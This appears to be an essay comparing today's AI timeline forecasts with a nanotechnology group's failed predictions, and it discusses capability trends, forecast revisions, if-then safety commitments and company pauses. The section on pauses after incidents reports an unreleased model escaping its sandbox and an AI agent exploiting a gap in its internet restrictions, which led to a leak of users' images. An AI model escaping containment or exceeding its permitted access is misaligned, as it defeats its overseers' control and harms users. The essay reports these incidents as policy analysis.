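METR tried to address the first and last of these in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a good research question is more like these tests than like fixing a program,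 so the results count against forecasts that simply extend the software trend to all research.

Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that the trend misleads. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied, and that the gap was widening. Five months is a short period, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures, but he measured the work that the forecasts are about.

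### Whether AI has begun to speed up AI research

CRN expected growth to become explosive when factories could build factories. The corresponding step in AI is for AI to speed up AI research, and until late 2026 there was little outside evidence that this had begun. On 5 November METR published an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

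This surprised some well-informed people. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the safety document for its Claude Opus 5.5 model.

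The finding is important, but it covers only Anthropic and relies on the company's own version of a benchmark index. Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. People also still direct the research. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with progress only 1.9 times as fast. Either they exaggerated, or much of the progress depends on something other than how quickly staff work, such as the supply of computers for experiments.

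Faster progress also doesn't necessarily become runaway progress. That happens only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That assumes more than METR's estimate can support, especially when Naam's data suggest otherwise. Still, Phoenix never had any measured speedup to extrapolate from.

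### Forecasting models and changing dates

A measured trend lets a forecaster write down a model that others can attack. In its simplest form, if the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it will reach a target H after:

t = d × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, it must double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. At four months per doubling, it reaches that target in July 2028, and at seven months, in April 2030. If the starting value is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the first date moves by only about five months. The doubling time matters much more, and so does the assumption that a model with a one-year horizon on tests could do a year of real research. CRN did not give its readers a comparable model, in which they could dispute the starting value or the doubling time and see how the date changes.

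Having a model does not make a forecast right, and forecasters who look at the same evidence still disagree widely. Some of the disagreement comes from forecasting different things. The dates below come from OpenAI's stated target, the forecasting site Metaculus, Jack Clark of Anthropic as reported by The Decoder, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.)

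| Source, 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Clark, May | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, June | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
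| Experts, June | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing that such AI exists before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Treating the two medians as one person's opinion gives a probability of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050, which is far from "almost certainly". However, the Institute thought recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

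AI forecasts have also moved in both directions. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later. Mowshowitz says many people shortened their timelines again after METR's November report.

Revisions in both directions are mildly reassuring, because forecasters who can predict which way their next revision will go should already have made it. CRN's main revision only moved its dates later. But a median date can slip even when the forecaster has made no mistake. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the expected wait never shortens, so each year without the technology moves the median one year later. CRN's "almost certainly" dates also slipped, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

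### Mistakes that AI forecasters could repeat

Some lessons from CRN's failure do not depend on the chemistry. The clearest is that good evidence of rapid progress does not justify near-certainty about when the goal will be reached. CRN hurt its record most by saying "almost certainly" about the latest dates in its forecast. An AI forecaster who thinks 2028 is the most likely year can still give a substantial chance to 2040 or later.

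CRN also assumed that the last stages would be quick. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption about AI in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing an AI that could rewrite itself. As Garfinkel points out, AI progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Forecasts that AI will go from helping researchers to replacing them within months deserve the same suspicion. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest one place where the last stage could be slow.

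Funding is a less obvious problem for AI, which already has it. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a review of why Drexler's 1986 prediction of assemblers within 30 years failed, asks why the military never paid for them. A strong motive does not always lead to a program. The review's author once thought that credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching nanotechnology would probably have been enough to get it built, but later gave up this view, partly after reading about the Manhattan Project and seeing how the world responded to COVID.

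AI forecasters make a similar assumption whenever they extend a trend that rising investment helped to produce. If the four companies' spending grew by 77% a year for three more years, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. Investors may refuse to pay that much, and governments or the companies may choose to slow down. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend would slow for a different reason in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It still gave a median of three years to AI with general human abilities.

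Some AI scenarios also depend directly on molecular manufacturing. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky's most extreme growth figures applied to the period after an AI had obtained nanotechnology. Jones notes that many people in Silicon Valley expect advanced AI to develop nanotechnology rapidly. He thinks this would be plausible if politics alone had held the field back, but that AI may not help if Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology. Forecasts of AI's physical effects can therefore face the same engineering problem as CRN's forecast, even if the forecasts about AI itself are sound.

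### Judging from one remembered failure

People who compare AI with CRN usually already know that CRN was wrong, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. Suppose twenty small groups have independently forecast a world-changing technology within a decade. A reader doesn't know whether such groups are right 10% or 50% of the time and thinks both rates equally likely, so she gives the next group a 30% chance of being right.

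Somebody then tells her about a group that was wrong. If he picked the group at random, its failure is evidence for the lower figure, because it had a 90% chance of being wrong if the groups are usually wrong and a 50% chance otherwise. Her estimate of the chance that the next group is right should fall to about 24%. If he searched the twenty for a failure, he was almost certain to find one under either figure, because even at 50% the chance that all twenty were right is about one in a million. Her estimate should then stay at 30%.

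CRN's case resembles the AI debate in ways unrelated to its failure, such as the arms-race argument, so a fair-minded person might have chosen it as a comparison without knowing how it ended. But people would probably cite it less often if nanofactories had arrived in 2015. It is therefore weak evidence about AI dates, and the measured trends should count for much more. It is better evidence about how far to trust a small group's confidence, because CRN's founders had thought about their subject for years and were still badly overconfident.

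A larger sample of past warnings would help. The forum post that drew the comment about CRN asked for a list of past warnings about new technologies, and suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile it. The list would include well-founded warnings, such as those about nuclear weapons. It would also record whether the people giving each warning were building the technology, and whether their claims could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Yudkowsky's failed forecast of AI by 2020 would also belong on the list, and is more relevant to short AI timelines than anything CRN wrote.

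Some of the shortest AI timelines come from companies that build AI and raise money on its prospects, whereas CRN's founders, Phoenix and Treder, had no laboratory and little to gain from a nanofactory. The companies' staff see unreleased systems, so they know more than outsiders do. But they also have a financial reason to believe that success is near, and CRN's founders predicted nanofactories too early even without that incentive.

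## How AI organizations can plan when their dates may be wrong

Forecasters who expect powerful AI soon have better evidence than CRN had, but they may still be wrong, and an organization can decide in advance what it will do if they are. CRN made no such plan, and its whole case depended on urgency, as Treder acknowledged in 2008. When a case depends on urgency, people have a reason to stop listening once the date passes, even if some of the proposals are still sound. A study of whether nanofactories were possible would have been as useful in 2021 as in 2003, but a politician who supported it because nanofactories would "almost certainly" exist by 2020 would no longer have had that reason.

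CRN's history can't show how much a missed date harms an organization. CRN went quiet in about 2008, seven years before its original "likely" date, and governments had ignored its proposals before any of its dates had passed. AI organizations get far more attention, which they could lose if their dates prove wrong.

### The credibility cost of a missed date

*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought, warns that if a forecast names a single year and that year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss both the forecasters and their community. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction, although he says it was meant as an illustration.

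A forecast is often much less certain than the single year used to summarize it suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave more than a 10% chance that it would come after 2050 or never. Shortening his forecast to "2028" turns it into a prediction he thought would probably be wrong.

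The argument for warning people anyway is that silence may do more harm than a false alarm. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter supposes that a wolf would do a shepherd 100 times as much harm as giving a warning. The shepherd should then shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. But his neighbours might lose only ten times as much to the wolf as they lose by answering him, so they should come only if the chance is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, the shepherd should shout but his neighbours should stay at home. After twenty false alarms, nobody answers the next warning, even if there is a wolf.

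A small group warning a government is in much the same position, since the group cares most about one danger and the government has many others to handle. The group can keep the government's attention for longer if its requests are easy to meet. It might ask for a study when the risk is 5%, and wait for stronger evidence before asking for expensive controls.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) tries to argue for action without relying on dates. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models until it is safe to proceed. She argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, so it is time to work on solutions. Her argument is not tied to a particular year, but "too close" is still a claim about timing and would become less convincing if decades passed.

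Ord doesn't think uncertainty excuses delay either. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't.

### How much to bet on an early date

An organization also has to decide how much effort to put into work that is useful only if the technology arrives early. Suppose, for example, that it can do only one of two projects, and use made-up values for each. Project A is worth 10 if the technology arrives within three years and nothing if it arrives later. Project B is worth 4 whenever the technology arrives. The average value of A is 10 times the chance of arrival within three years, given that the technology arrives eventually, so A is better only if that chance is above 40%.

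Early arrival may also be the more dangerous case, because people will have had less time to prepare, and useful work might then prevent more harm. If work counts w times as much in the early case, A is worth 10pw and B is worth 4pw + 4(1 − p), so A is better when:

p > 2 ÷ (2 + 3w)

If w is 3, A needs only about an 18% chance. *Timelines to what*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, weights arrival before 2029 three times as heavily as arrival between 2029 and 2036. Its author admits that the ratios may be "totally wrong" because they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question.

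But greater danger does not always make work more useful. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* separates the probability of a timeline from "leverage", the difference that work makes if that timeline comes true. If three years is too short for most work to have much effect, w could be below 1. If w is 0.5, A needs a chance of about 57%.

The forecasts in Ord's essay show how much the choice between A and B can depend on w, which nobody has measured. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so with these payoffs he should choose B even if w is 3. Kokotajlo's 27% chance by the end of 2028, slightly under three years after the essay, favours B if w is 1 and A if w is 3.

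People who expect AI very soon can reply that hedging wastes time they do not have. If the next two or three years are decisive, a team that splits its effort between two projects may finish neither in time. *Timelines to what* argues that someone who would be 40% more effective each year with a master's degree may still reduce the risks more by concentrating on short timelines. Preparing for early arrival can still have some value if the technology comes late because, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out, people who work on short timelines form a research community that can later turn to other problems.

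This argument is strong for some people but poor for a whole field. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people should prepare for different timelines even if they all believe the same dates, with staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students preparing for longer ones.

If everyone worked on the case where AI arrives early, the field would miss out on projects that take years and are less valuable if started late. Forethought gives the example of building up an AI safety community in China, and Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be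 later, which favours quick projects and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### Commitments triggered by capabilities

Organizations can avoid part of this problem by tying their plans to what AI can do. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to put certain protections in place if its AI reaches a certain capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a "tripwire" for AI that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The company need not take difficult and costly precautions until a model can do this. After that, it has to guard against theft as well as misuse. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because users may find ways to trick it, and anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that training produces) may be able to undo the refusals.

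Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this principle in September 2023. It grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, mainly to guard against chemical and biological weapons, and developed software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

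A trigger of this kind does not depend on a date, so a company that expects dangerous AI in 2027 and one that expects it in 2045 can make the same promise. CRN could have asked governments to open negotiations as soon as a laboratory built a tool that could make the parts of another tool, and that request would still make sense in 2026.

But a trigger can come too late. Phoenix expected the last steps to a nanofactory to take much less time than building institutions, so CRN would have needed to choose a much earlier achievement as its trigger. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable national spy agencies is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. A company that began this work only when a model crossed the threshold would be years behind.

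It has also been hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

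Williams and Freund also point out that the original policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could force the company to adopt very costly protections or even pause. People can also change their minds about a condition once AI meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should now act as if they had made the promises somebody might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or broke out of containment in a toy example.

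### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

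| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument to a higher standard, probably with much stronger security |
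| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue security research, log all critical AI development and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument covering users, thieves, company insiders and the AI itself |

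Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can show this and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation CRN feared most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

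The earlier pledge was weaker than it looked, because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors did not meet similar standards. But a critic quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. An organization can lose trust by abandoning a promise, much as it can by missing a date, and in both cases a more modest initial statement would have been safer.

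Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a commitment Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, due every three to six months, but worried that the company would still largely be assessing its own work.

Version 3.0 also introduced a public list of safety goals, some with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a target of 1 January 2027 for building a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, and finished on 6 October 2026. The goals are not binding and Anthropic judges its own success, but setting target dates for them is sensible because a company controls its own work much more than it controls when a technology arrives.

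### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company paused training its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this pause to several security failures. In one, an AI agent exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. In early December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

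An incident is harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score, so a company that would otherwise keep going may stop after one. But this only helps if somebody notices the incident and it is small enough to recover from, and in the arms race that CRN imagined, the first clear incident might have been a war.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, said the September pause hurt the company competitively and that they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

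They wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal could therefore face the same measurement problem as Anthropic's policy.

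Anthropic slowed down without an incident or a formal trigger. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. A company can evidently slow down without a prior commitment, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

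### Measures useful on any timeline

Some measures are worth having whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Incident reports and audits deal largely with systems that already exist, so they are useful immediately. California enacted some of these measures in SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Williams and Freund note that it also mandates quarterly risk reports. Officials will have two decades of reports to learn from if AI that can replace researchers is twenty years away, and even if it is two years away, they will at least know whom to ask and what has already gone wrong.

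A plan can also suit every timeline and still have serious drawbacks. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that anyone who changes strategy with each new model needs a more robust plan, and proposes a pause, which it says would work however fast AI develops. But the drawbacks of a pause depend heavily on the dates. If the danger is twenty years away, an indefinite pause starting now could delay useful medicines and other benefits for much of that time. Reporting rules would do far less harm if the forecast is wrong.

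SB 53 leaves most of the reporting to the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would add testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access much like an employee's. He also wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself, though he considers halting development completely infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could also help with capability triggers if they had the authority to say that a model had crossed a threshold when the company preferred to call the evidence ambiguous.
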